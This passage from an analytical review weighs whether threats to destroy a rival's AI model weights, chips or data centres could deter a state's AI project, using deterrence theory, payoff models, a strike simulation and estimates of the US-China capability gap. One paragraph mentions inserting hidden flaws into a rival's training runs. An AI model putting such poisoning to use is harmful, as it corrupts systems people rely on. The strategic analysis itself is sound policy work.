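An attack on weights is low on the escalation ladder, but it could still start a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can deter attacks on its AI just as it deters other attacks, if necessary with nuclear threats. A rival would then attack only if it knew it was about to be dominated and was willing to risk war to prevent that, and they doubt that both will always be true. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and that would have to change before MAIM worked as its supporters expect.

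The attacker also has to believe the attack will work. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a state can see the missiles coming, knows who sent them, and can be almost sure its own missiles will survive and do terrible damage. Nobody has that confidence in sabotage against AI. The owner can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training elsewhere. If the attacker isn't sure an attack would achieve much, the target has less reason to expect one.

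Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't depend on retaliation. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the doubt about success, because a preemptive attack also has to work.

Mazarr calls the threat not credible for a different reason, which is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to threats to cripple a whole national AI industry. It applies much less to an attack on model weights, which has to reach all the copies of one model. Because that attack is so limited, it is more credible but also achieves less.

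Mazarr's doubts about intelligence apply to both kinds of attack. A state would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. In their 2025 commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Timing is especially important for an attacker whose best result is a delay of some months. If it strikes too early, the target recovers before the months matter, and if it waits too long, the target may already be able to prevent or punish the attack.

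A covert attack may carry less risk of war than the critics suggest. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, unlike missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on its data centres, since this is their job. They also expect norms to change as governments grasp what ASI would mean, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves that description instead, and that sabotaging it can be self-defence.

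A cheap covert attack might therefore be worth making even for a few months' delay. But Delaney warns that the target's government might see more aggression in an attack than the attacker intended, because AI is so important to the country's economy and armed forces. The target can also deliberately make an attack riskier. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States commits itself in advance to massive retaliation, protects its projects and makes their progress hard to follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination between the two sides.

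Delaney thinks strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. An AI race could make that war more likely, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In wartime, an attacker no longer has to weigh a few months' delay against the risk of starting a conflict, although it still has to consider nuclear escalation.

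### What makes a preventive attack likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), is a more systematic study of the attacker's decision. A preventive attack is one that a state makes to keep the balance of power from turning against it. Burdette and Demelash set out the factors behind such attacks and applied them to three scenarios involving AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

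In issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) quotes the four main factors from a retitled version of the study: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and believes that force is a cost-effective way to prevent its decline.

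Destroying model weights has few downsides for the attacker, at least if the attack remains covert and limited. But it isn't very effective, because it delays the shift in power by only some months. A state that thought war was inevitable might still value those months as time to prepare. For any other state, the attack is worthwhile only if something else happens during the delay, such as its own project catching up or the target agreeing to negotiate.

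Burdette and Demelash similarly argue that leaders might gamble on war if they believed a rival's AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy them. But they would also have to believe that force could prevent this without leading to a general war that might destroy them anyway. The attacks most likely to stop a project, such as a large missile campaign, are also the most likely to cause a general war, while an attack on weights is less likely to do either.

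The first factor depends most on what leaders believe about AI. The study finds the odds of attack highest when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit to whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, lagging states can hope to catch up. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts, as far as outsiders can tell, don't see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. These views could change quickly, but a government that holds them has little reason to risk war for a delay of any length.

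The study also found that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the retitled version, repeats this finding. The finding is awkward for MAIM, whose central example is a state that attacks because its rival is about to get too far ahead. A state that already had AGI might find short delays more useful, because it could use every month to increase its lead. It might also have less to fear from retaliation. The threat of sabotage would then help the leader dominate, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

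Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who consider it highly probable, at one extreme and Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the other.

### Why an attack could still be rational

The best case for taking the attacker's threat seriously comes from a theory of why states fight. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states don't settle their disputes and avoid the losses of war.

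Suppose two states disagree about something worth 100. The stronger one has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and the weaker one 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

Fearon's theory gives two main reasons why states might fail to agree on such a division. Each may exaggerate its strength because the other lacks the information to check, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. Delaney thinks both problems are serious for AI and the second is worse. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but it is much harder to tell what is running inside. And if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises.

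In the example, if the weaker state expects the stronger one to gain such an advantage next year and take everything, it would do better to fight now for an expected 10 than to accept peace and end up with nothing. Delaney puts the chance that sole possession of ASI would lead to a decisive advantage at over 50%, and concludes that a war to prevent a rival from getting ASI could be rational. A sceptical commenter who had also studied the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because destroying an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is so difficult.

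Patell and Guest agree that states might risk nuclear war to remove a threat to their existence. They say promises of restraint may not reassure a rival, because a state with a decisive advantage could gain far more by breaking its promise than it would lose from penalties that seem severe today, and because its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. But they also think a rival is unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries, and each doubt makes a dangerous attack less attractive.

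The theory explains why a state might fight to prevent a rival from getting ASI, but it doesn't show that a state would fight just to postpone it. If losing its weights delayed the stronger state's advantage by a year, the weaker state would have risked war only to face the same problem a year later. A rational attacker frightened enough to accept that risk would probably want a more destructive attack. The target may therefore doubt that an attacker would carry out a threat against its weights, since the attack would achieve so little, and worry more about what the attacker would do if it really meant to stop the project.

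### How likely a state is to continue

Delaney puts rough numbers on these possibilities, estimating the probabilities of the three claims behind MAIM at 70%, 60% and 60%, though these are only one author's judgements. They imply a chance of about 25% that all three claims hold, and a probability for each way one could fail.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.70 | 30% |
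| China expects it but causes no delay of six months | 0.70 × 0.40 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States continues | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 | about 17% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 | about 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this whole process slows AI by at least six months. By the review's own definitions, however, attacks cause that much delay in both of the last two rows, which together have a 42% chance. The 25% is the chance that attacks cause this delay and the United States also gives way. It would rise to about 39% if all three estimates were ten points higher, and fall to 15% if they were ten points lower.

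If attacks did cause the delay, Delaney would expect the United States to back down more often than not. This seems to contradict Abecassis and the RAND paper, but Delaney's reasons have little to do with the lost months. Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and thinks the United States could meet most of its aims in a world where China also remained a great power. American leaders could also avoid appearing to surrender by saying they had slowed down because of their own safety concerns.

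American leaders might see backing down as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterwards. And they could continue if they had moved the work into protected underground data centres or spread training across many sites.

The 60% estimate for backing down also covers every attack on Delaney's list, including the nuclear ones. The chance that the United States would back down after losing only its model weights is presumably lower. An attack that damaged trust in the model might be an exception. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American training runs, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use its AI for military purposes even after a rebuild, so the effects of the attack could last much longer than the rebuild.

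These estimates leave out one way deterrence could succeed. Delaney notes that if the American government thought China would very probably attack and the United States would then back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. China would then have no project to attack, or would be unable to find it.

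## The case that only repeated attacks would hold a rival back

A state that can rebuild its model within months might still give up the project if it expected to lose every model it built. On this view, how long one rebuild takes matters less than whether the attacker can strike again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. An attacker who can't end the programme with one attack has to keep damaging it, or at least convince the target's leaders that the damage would continue.

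### Harm still to come

The idea comes from the theory of coercion, the study of how states use threats and violence to change one another's choices. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the theory's modern form to Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes coercion from brute force. A state uses brute force to take or destroy something whether or not the opponent cooperates, and coercion to make the opponent cooperate for fear of what will happen otherwise. Schelling writes that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, but that the power to hurt, which coercion relies on, is "most successful when held in reserve".

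Past harm can't coerce a victim by itself, because giving in won't undo it. It coerces only by showing what may follow. Schelling's example is the Mexican War, in which American forces shelled Vera Cruz until it surrendered. The Mexican government then understood what could happen to its capital, and the Americans could trade Mexico City for what they wanted without spelling out the threat. The Americans still had the guns to attack again, whereas an attacker who can destroy a model's weights only once has no comparable threat left afterward.

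The target must also be able to avoid the harm by complying. Schelling compares coercion to the holds that police use to walk someone to jail, which hurt when the captive resists and ease when the captive moves. A repeatable attack on weights could work this way if the attacker struck whenever the target resumed its project and left it alone otherwise. The attacker would have to show that it could stop as well as continue.

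Coercion also works only if the victim would lose less by complying than by suffering the harm. A state would probably lose less from a four-month setback than from giving up AGI, but a long series of such setbacks might be worse than giving it up. Schelling notes that during the early air raids of 1940, the bombs were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency that disrupted transport and made people late for work. A government that expected to lose a model only once would probably also see the loss as an inefficiency.

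An attacker that can strike only once has some influence until it does. But the target knows it would have to rebuild at most once, and can plan for that. It might even prefer to provoke the attack early, while the model is still easy to replace. Deterrence depends on what the target believes, so an attacker that could not strike again could still try to bluff. The bluff would be less convincing once the target had learned how the first attack worked and taken precautions.

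Libicki (2009), in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a study for the US Air Force, treats the ability to retaliate repeatedly as a separate test of whether threats in cyberspace can deter. A state threatening retaliation must also know who attacked it and be able to put something the attacker values at risk. Repetition matters less for nuclear weapons, since one round of retaliation could destroy a country. After a retaliatory cyberattack, the target's government, armed forces and most of its computers still work, and its leaders can ask what else they have to fear.

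Libicki writes that cyberattacks "deplete themselves quickly", which would make repeated attacks hard to sustain. How far this applies to attacks on model weights depends on how well the target adapts. Libicki also says that damage in cyberspace is hard to predict or even understand. An attacker planning a second strike on a model would need to know whether the first had destroyed every copy and how far the target had got in rebuilding it.

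### How often an attacker would have to strike

Suppose a project needs 12 months of work with a functioning model, and rebuilding the model after an attack takes 4 months. If an attacker destroys the weights once, at the start, the project finishes in month 16 instead of month 12.

Suppose the attacker strikes at the start and every 6 months after that. In each 6-month period, the target spends 4 months rebuilding and 2 making new progress. If the progress accumulates, the target needs six periods and finishes in month 36. But if some step takes 3 unbroken months with a functioning model, the project never finishes, because the target never has more than 2 in a row.

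If an attacker strikes every T months, each rebuild takes D months and the project needs W months of work, the target can work for T − D months after each rebuild. It suffers n attacks, where n is W / (T − D) rounded up, and finishes after W + nD months. If T is no greater than D, it makes no progress.

| Attacks | Months of work after each rebuild | Project finishes | Can the target complete a 3-month step? |
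|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 12 | Month 16 | Yes |
| Every 12 months | 8 | Month 20 | Yes |
| Every 8 months | 4 | Month 24 | Yes |
| Every 6 months | 2 | Month 36, without such a step | No |
| Every 5 months | 1 | Month 60, without such a step | No |
| Every 4 months | 0 | Never | No |

Yearly attacks are barely worse for the target than a single attack. The delay becomes severe only as the interval between attacks approaches the time the target needs to rebuild. An attacker that can strike again will therefore stop a project only if it strikes that often and continues for as long as the target keeps trying.

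The date of the first attack matters too. If the attacks still came every 6 months but began in month 6 instead of at the start, the target would do half its work undisturbed and finish in month 24. It might also complete its 3-month step before the first attack. The attacker therefore does best to begin early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

These figures assume that every rebuild takes as long as the last, which probably overstates the delay. The median inputs in Epoch AI's study of training runs imply that better algorithms and cheaper hardware make computing about four times as productive each year. If the target used the whole gain to retrain faster, the time needed to rebuild a given model would halve every six months. Attacks every six months would then cause rebuilds of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, and the project would finish midway through month 20 instead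 of in month 36. In practice the target would be restoring a better model each time, which would take more computing, so the project would probably finish between those two dates.

An intelligence recursion would make the attacker's task harder still. If a functioning model let the target do research ten times as fast, it could do 12 months' work in about five weeks, well within the two months between a rebuild and the next attack. To prevent this, the attacker would have to strike at intervals of little more than five months. Hendrycks, in a post that MIRI quotes, says a recursion would likely take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. But MIRI's essay says others think a recursion could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. If so, a single undisturbed stretch would be enough for the target to complete one.

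### What survives the loss of weights

Whether a project's progress accumulates despite repeated attacks depends on where that progress is stored. An attack on the weights destroys the trained model, any unfinished successor, and anything those models had learned that nobody had recorded in another form. Much of what the project produces is outside the model and survives, including code, training data, records of which experiments worked, and what the staff have learned. Data and designs that the model generated also survive if someone saved them elsewhere.

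During an intelligence recursion, the discoveries a model has already passed on can help to train its replacement, which favours the target. But if AI systems did nearly all of the research, the human staff might no longer understand the project well enough to continue without them, and rebuilding could take much longer than the training itself.

A long training run is the step most likely to need unbroken time. If the trend Epoch AI measured continued, the longest runs would last nearly six months in 2026, so an attacker who destroyed everything every five months could prevent the target from completing one. But the target could use more chips for a shorter time, settle for a smaller model, or keep one checkpoint out of reach and resume the run from there. To stop a project for good, the attacker would therefore have to find every copy of the checkpoints in each attack.

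### A simulation of repeated strikes on chips

No one seems to have published an estimate of how repeated attacks on weights would affect a project. The closest work is a quantitative model of physical strikes on AI hardware, posted by its author on the online forum LessWrong. Delaney mentored the author, and Abecassis and Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, gave feedback.

The author first sets a target for the amount of computing needed to train an AI that could automate AI research, or one that is superintelligent. The target is in "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as well as better hardware. An algorithm that halves the calculations needed is equivalent to twice as many chips. The author then takes one forecast of how fast the world's stock of AI chips will grow, and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate what share the United States and China will each have and how they will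 distribute their chips among data centres. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI computing, and this share falls to 9% by the date of the strike because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.

Another model estimates how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more computing power. Finally, the author removes the chips destroyed in the strike, runs the forecast again, and measures how much later the country reaches the target. The author varies the share of the country's chips destroyed, whether the strike also hits chip production, whether the attacker strikes once or continues, and whether the country gives its surviving chips to one developer.

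| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-time, on data centres | 50–90% of existing chips | Very little delay |
| One-time, on chip production | Most future supply | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the strike comes late |
| One-time, on both | Existing chips and future supply | Little increase in the peak, but strikes stay effective for longer |
| Persistent | 90% of existing chips, then 90% of each month's additions, with production also damaged | Much greater delay |

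A single strike on data centres does little because most of the chips a country will use are still to come. As an illustration, suppose that its stock would normally triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. If an attacker destroys 90 units at the start and then stops, the country keeps 10, adds the planned 200, and ends the year with 210, or 70% of what it would have had. If the attacker also destroys 90% of every addition, the country ends with 30, or 10%. The effect is stronger in the simulation because extra chips bring diminishing returns to research, so the first chips a country loses matter less than the last.

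Overall, the author estimates that strikes would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Strikes in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any scenario, including the persistent one. By that time the target has most of the chips it needs, and its algorithms are improving so fast that even a small surviving stock can be enough to reach superintelligence. The author concludes that strikes on hardware can delay a determined state but can't stop it indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion about deterrence in general without a simulation.

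The target can also reduce the damage by reorganising. In the simulation, the state can give nine-tenths of its surviving chips, and of all later additions, to its leading developer. The developer then uses them only for research and development, whereas before the strike it used 37% of its best computing to serve customers. This almost cancels the effect of a one-time strike that hits both data centres and chip production.

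Suppose the leading developer originally had a fifth of the country's chips and used 63% of them for research, which comes to 12.6% of the national stock. If a strike then destroys 90% of the country's chips and the state gives the developer nine-tenths of the rest, the developer has 9% of the original stock for research. The strike has destroyed most of the country's chips but cut its most dangerous project's research computing by less than a third. The author finds that a weaker attack, on production alone, could even leave the leading developer with more computing than it would otherwise have had, which could speed up the project the attacker meant to delay.

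The author expects an effective strike to involve several dozen sites and thinks it would be almost infeasible for China to carry one out. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to operate far from home, and would damage its own supply of imported chips. If the United States then retaliated in proportion, China would end up further behind than it was before the strike.

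### What the simulation leaves uncertain

The results depend heavily on assuming that the target keeps racing and replaces its hardware on schedule. The author admits that investors and insurers might refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign power kept destroying, but suggests that a government might take over the cost. Supply could be a bigger obstacle than money. According to a security report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025), many data centre components are on back order for years, so damage to the right one could stop a site from operating for months or longer. China makes many of these parts and could delay shipments. If repairs took that long, the simulation would understate the delay, and an attacker could strike less often.

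The simulation also assumes that AI will greatly speed up the improvement of algorithms. This is why the delay is so short in the final year, when the target needs fewer and fewer chips to reach the same capability. If algorithms improved more slowly, a shortage of chips would delay the project longer. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, because the rapid improvement that makes a rival's project most alarming also makes it hardest to stop by destroying hardware.

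The persistent scenario assumes that the attacker can keep destroying 90% of new chips month after month. In practice this would mean a continuing war against a nuclear power. The author notes that such a campaign would make it much harder to negotiate peace afterwards. Schelling's requirement of an assurance helps explain why. After years of bombing, the target's leaders would have little reason to believe that giving up their project would end the attacks, and they would have a strong incentive to get a weapon that could force the attacker to stop.

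### From chips to weights

The simulation does not include attacks on weights, but part of its reasoning also applies to them. Destroying a model leaves the target with its chips, and more arrive while it rebuilds. The target can also shift computing to retraining, for example by pausing services to customers. A developer that had spent 37% of its computing on customers would have nearly 60% more for the rebuild, enough to cut a 4-month training run to about two and a half months if training speed rose in proportion. The simulation therefore gives no reason to think a single attack on weights would delay a well-equipped target by years.

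Destroying 90% of a country's chips has some effect, whereas destroying nine of ten copies of a model achieves almost nothing. But an attacker who destroyed every copy would leave the project without a working version of its best AI, which no strike in the simulation does. If the attacker could do this every time the project finished rebuilding, it could hold an AI-driven research programme near the level of its older models without destroying any hardware.

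That is probably the best argument for the third position. A campaign against weights would need to be more thorough than one against chips, but each attack would carry less risk of war. The write-up of the simulation also leaves open the possibility that cyberattacks alone could keep states from using AI to automate research, but stresses that nobody knows how effective they would be. Until that is known, governments have little basis for relying on the threat of such attacks.

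### Sabotage as a permanent condition

The target may also retaliate. If both states can strike repeatedly, each may sabotage the other indefinitely while both continue their projects.

This is roughly what happened in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, in which participants play governments and AI companies. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis names two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, and says the American and Chinese players commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This led to a stable slowdown on both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes stop AI development altogether in a game.

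Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The evidence is also indirect, because the people running a game decide how much damage an attack does. If they assume that sabotage only slows a project, the players will find that it does. But the exercises show that people playing a government often carry on under repeated attack. Their situation seems to match the middle rows of the earlier table, where attacks are frequent enough to do significant damage but too far apart to prevent progress.

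Repeated sabotage by both sides may also lose much of its coercive force. Schelling writes that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but one side's pain does not reduce the other's. Lost months are more like strength, because equal delays leave neither state further behind. And if a state expects its rival to continue the sabotage even after it stops its project, the sabotage gives it no reason to stop.

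In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A state that sabotages gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other sabotages. So both sabotage and get 1, though they could have had 3. Root's game has the same structure. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

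Playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can make cooperation easier, since a state that sabotages now may suffer for it later. Suppose a state that sabotages once faces permanent sabotage in return. With the numbers above, it gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But if a breakthrough could raise the lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 20, each state would have to value the next round about 89% as much as the present one. A state that thought someone might soon win the race would be unlikely to value later rounds that much.

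Root's results for the race are pessimistic in this way. Root adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new arms that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible in the models, under some conditions, only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, or AI that does not act as its developers intend.

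Sabotage still happens in Root's equilibrium, whereas successful deterrence would make it unnecessary. Both the games and the exercises therefore count against the simplest version of the third position, that the ability to strike again is enough to deter a rival. States that can attack repeatedly may settle into a slower race. To hold a rival back, the attacker would have to make it nearly pointless for the rival to continue, as in the last rows of the table, and offer to stop.

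### Repetition within MAIM

The supporters of MAIM would accept much of this, because their escalation ladder already provides for another attack if the first fails to stop the project. In the discussion under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post by Hendrycks about the proposal, a commenter quotes the passage in which leaders consider physical attacks on data centres if milder forms of sabotage fail ("should these measures falter").

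Trying the milder measures first can also make each later threat more believable, as Abecassis suggests in MIRI's essay. A threat to bomb data centres would be harder to dismiss as a bluff if the state making it had already carried out a series of smaller attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't depend on the loss of one model being enough to deter the target, because they expect the target to fear what comes next. Someone who thinks only repeated attacks would work also relies on harm that the attacker has yet to inflict. This narrows the disagreement about whether a setback of months is enough. Both sides could agree that the attacker must be able to do further harm, but disagree about whether it has to come from the same kind of attack.

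Repeating an attack on weights would keep each step limited and covert. An attacker whose method works only once could instead escalate to a different one, but each step would be more dangerous for the attacker than the last, and only so many steps are available before open war. A target that had blocked the low-risk attacks could continue its project and wait to see whether the attacker would risk the more dangerous ones. Its leaders might well doubt it, for the same reasons that strikes on a nuclear power's territory are hard to believe. They would have much less room for doubt if the attacker could destroy the next model with as little risk as the last.

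## How long a delay must be to change a state's decision

The threat of a delay changes a state's decision only if racing under that threat looks worse than holding back. A simple model assigns numbers to both options. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the quantities, but they show which quantities matter.

### An illustrative model

The model has five quantities:

- V is the value to the target of finishing the race first.
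- W is the value of finishing second.
- p is the chance that an attacker succeeds in destroying the target's model weights.
- q is the chance that the target still finishes first after a successful attack.
- c is the direct loss from the attack, mainly the cost of training the model again.

If the target always finishes first when no attack succeeds, the value of racing is

(1 − p)V + p[qV + (1 − q)W] − pc.

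The length of the delay affects the state's decision only through its effect on q. A longer rebuild gives the rival more time to overtake.

Suppose V is 100, W is 0, c is 5 and p is 0.8. Racing is then worth 20 + 80q − 4, or 16 + 80q, where q is the target's chance of finishing first after a delay. If a three-month delay leaves the target a 90% chance, racing is worth 88. If a twelve-month delay leaves it a 20% chance, racing is worth 32.

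If both states could hold back together and the target valued that outcome at 40, it would race under the threat of a three-month delay but hold back under the threat of a twelve-month one. If it had to stop alone while its rival continued, it could expect about 0, the value of coming second, so it would race under either threat, much as Rehman and colleagues argued. Even if a successful attack always made the target lose the race, stopping alone would be the better choice only if the attack had a more than 95% chance of success.

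The chance of a successful attack, p, matters just as much. At p = 0.4, racing is worth 58 + 40q, which is more than 40 even when q is zero, so no delay, however long, deters the target. With these values, p must be above 0.57 for any delay to deter it.

| Chance of a successful attack | 3-month delay (q = 0.9) | 12-month delay (q = 0.2) | Target can no longer win (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94 | 66 | 58 |
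| 80% | 88 | 32 | 16 |
| 100% | 85 | 15 | −5 |

In the same model, the target's average loss from the threat is p[(1 − q)(V − W) + c]. The threat deters only if this loss exceeds the difference between V and the value of restraint, which is 60 here. At p = 0.8, the average loss is 12 for a three-month delay and 68 for a twelve-month delay. Making the attack certain would add only 3 to the loss from the short delay but 17 to the loss from the long one. An attacker who can cause only short delays therefore gains little by becoming more reliable.

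Cautious leaders, of the kind MIRI describes, would be easier to deter. Suppose they prefer a guaranteed 40 to any gamble with less than a 63% chance of 100. Ignoring c, they would hold back if their overall chance of finishing first fell below 63%. A 40% chance of attack could deter them only if a successful attack left them less than an 8% chance of finishing first. The three-month threat in the example would still fail, because it leaves the target with a 92% overall chance of finishing first.

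The target might also lose the race without any attack. If its chance of winning undisturbed were 60% and p were 0.4, racing would be worth 34 + 40q. An attack that cut q to 0.1 would reduce this to 38, just below the value of mutual restraint. A fairly unreliable threat can therefore deter the target in a close race, because the target already expects less from racing.

### The cost of waiting

A delay of months also reduces the prize's value slightly because the prize comes later. Economists express impatience as a yearly discount rate. At 10% a year, a prize of 100 that arrives six months late is worth about 95. Waiting alone would reduce its value to 40 only if the delay lasted nearly ten years.

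Politicians may be less patient than that, especially if they expect to leave office before the project finishes. At a discount rate of 50% a year, a six-month delay would remove about 18% of the prize, still far short of the 60 points needed in the example. A state with no serious rival would therefore have little reason to give up AGI over a delay of months. Any real deterrent effect has to come from the chance that someone else finishes first.

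### Comparing the delay with the lead

A target that loses its weights will probably lose the race if rebuilding them takes longer than its lead, which its leaders can only estimate. Suppose their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the expected lead, so that an expected lead of eight months could easily turn out to be four or twelve. The 90% and 20% chances in the example then fit an expected lead of about eight and a half months.

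The next table shows how long a rebuild must take for the target to prefer mutual restraint. It uses the same values as before (V = 100, W = 0, c = 5, restraint worth 40).

| Expected lead | Attack certain to succeed | 80% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.2 months | 3.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.0 months | 7.3 months |
| 6 months | 6.4 months | 7.6 months | 10.9 months |
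| 8 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months | 14.6 months |
| 12 months | 12.8 months | 15.1 months | 21.9 months |

The delay must be longer than the target state's lead in every case, by about a quarter if the attack has an 80% chance of success and by about four-fifths if it has a 60% chance. Other values for the prize and for restraint would change these margins, but a threat of "some months" can't be assessed without knowing how far ahead the target is.

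### How far ahead the United States is

Published estimates of the American lead over China run from about three months to about eight, with one range extending to a year. Most are made by taking a Chinese model and finding when an American model first did equally well on the same tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) estimates the lag for models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. The best such model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day that no better open model appeared. Such an estimate therefore depends partly on how recently a Chinese laboratory has released a model.

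The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag, about 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and judged this typical of the gap between the two countries. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. It then looks for the American model whose ability matches the Chinese model's. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

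DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably the better guide to how useful a model would be for unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

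Two months after the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implied a gap of about six months between Chinese and American models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that China is 3 to 12 months behind the United States, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Other estimates compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. They provide a rough check on the national gap because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)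 gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cyber capability alone.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, which is Chinese, with earlier closed models | 93 days |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
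| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months |
| Center for a New American Security, 2026, in 虎嗅网 | China with the United States | 3–12 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open models with closed ones | 4 months on average |

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reported. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the AI entrepreneur 祁 thinks the United States has pulled ahead again (*美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 2026). After the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder and less public tests to its main index in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 considers the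 new tests a fairer measure of the abilities that now matter, such as working alone for long periods.

In the model, with an 80% chance of success, a six-month delay, Delaney's threshold, is long enough to change the target's decision if the target expects a lead of less than about five months. Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures for the lead are below that limit, but both of CAISI's are not. Two American officials who agreed about how long a rebuild would take could therefore still disagree about whether the threat should worry them.

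### What the published gaps leave out

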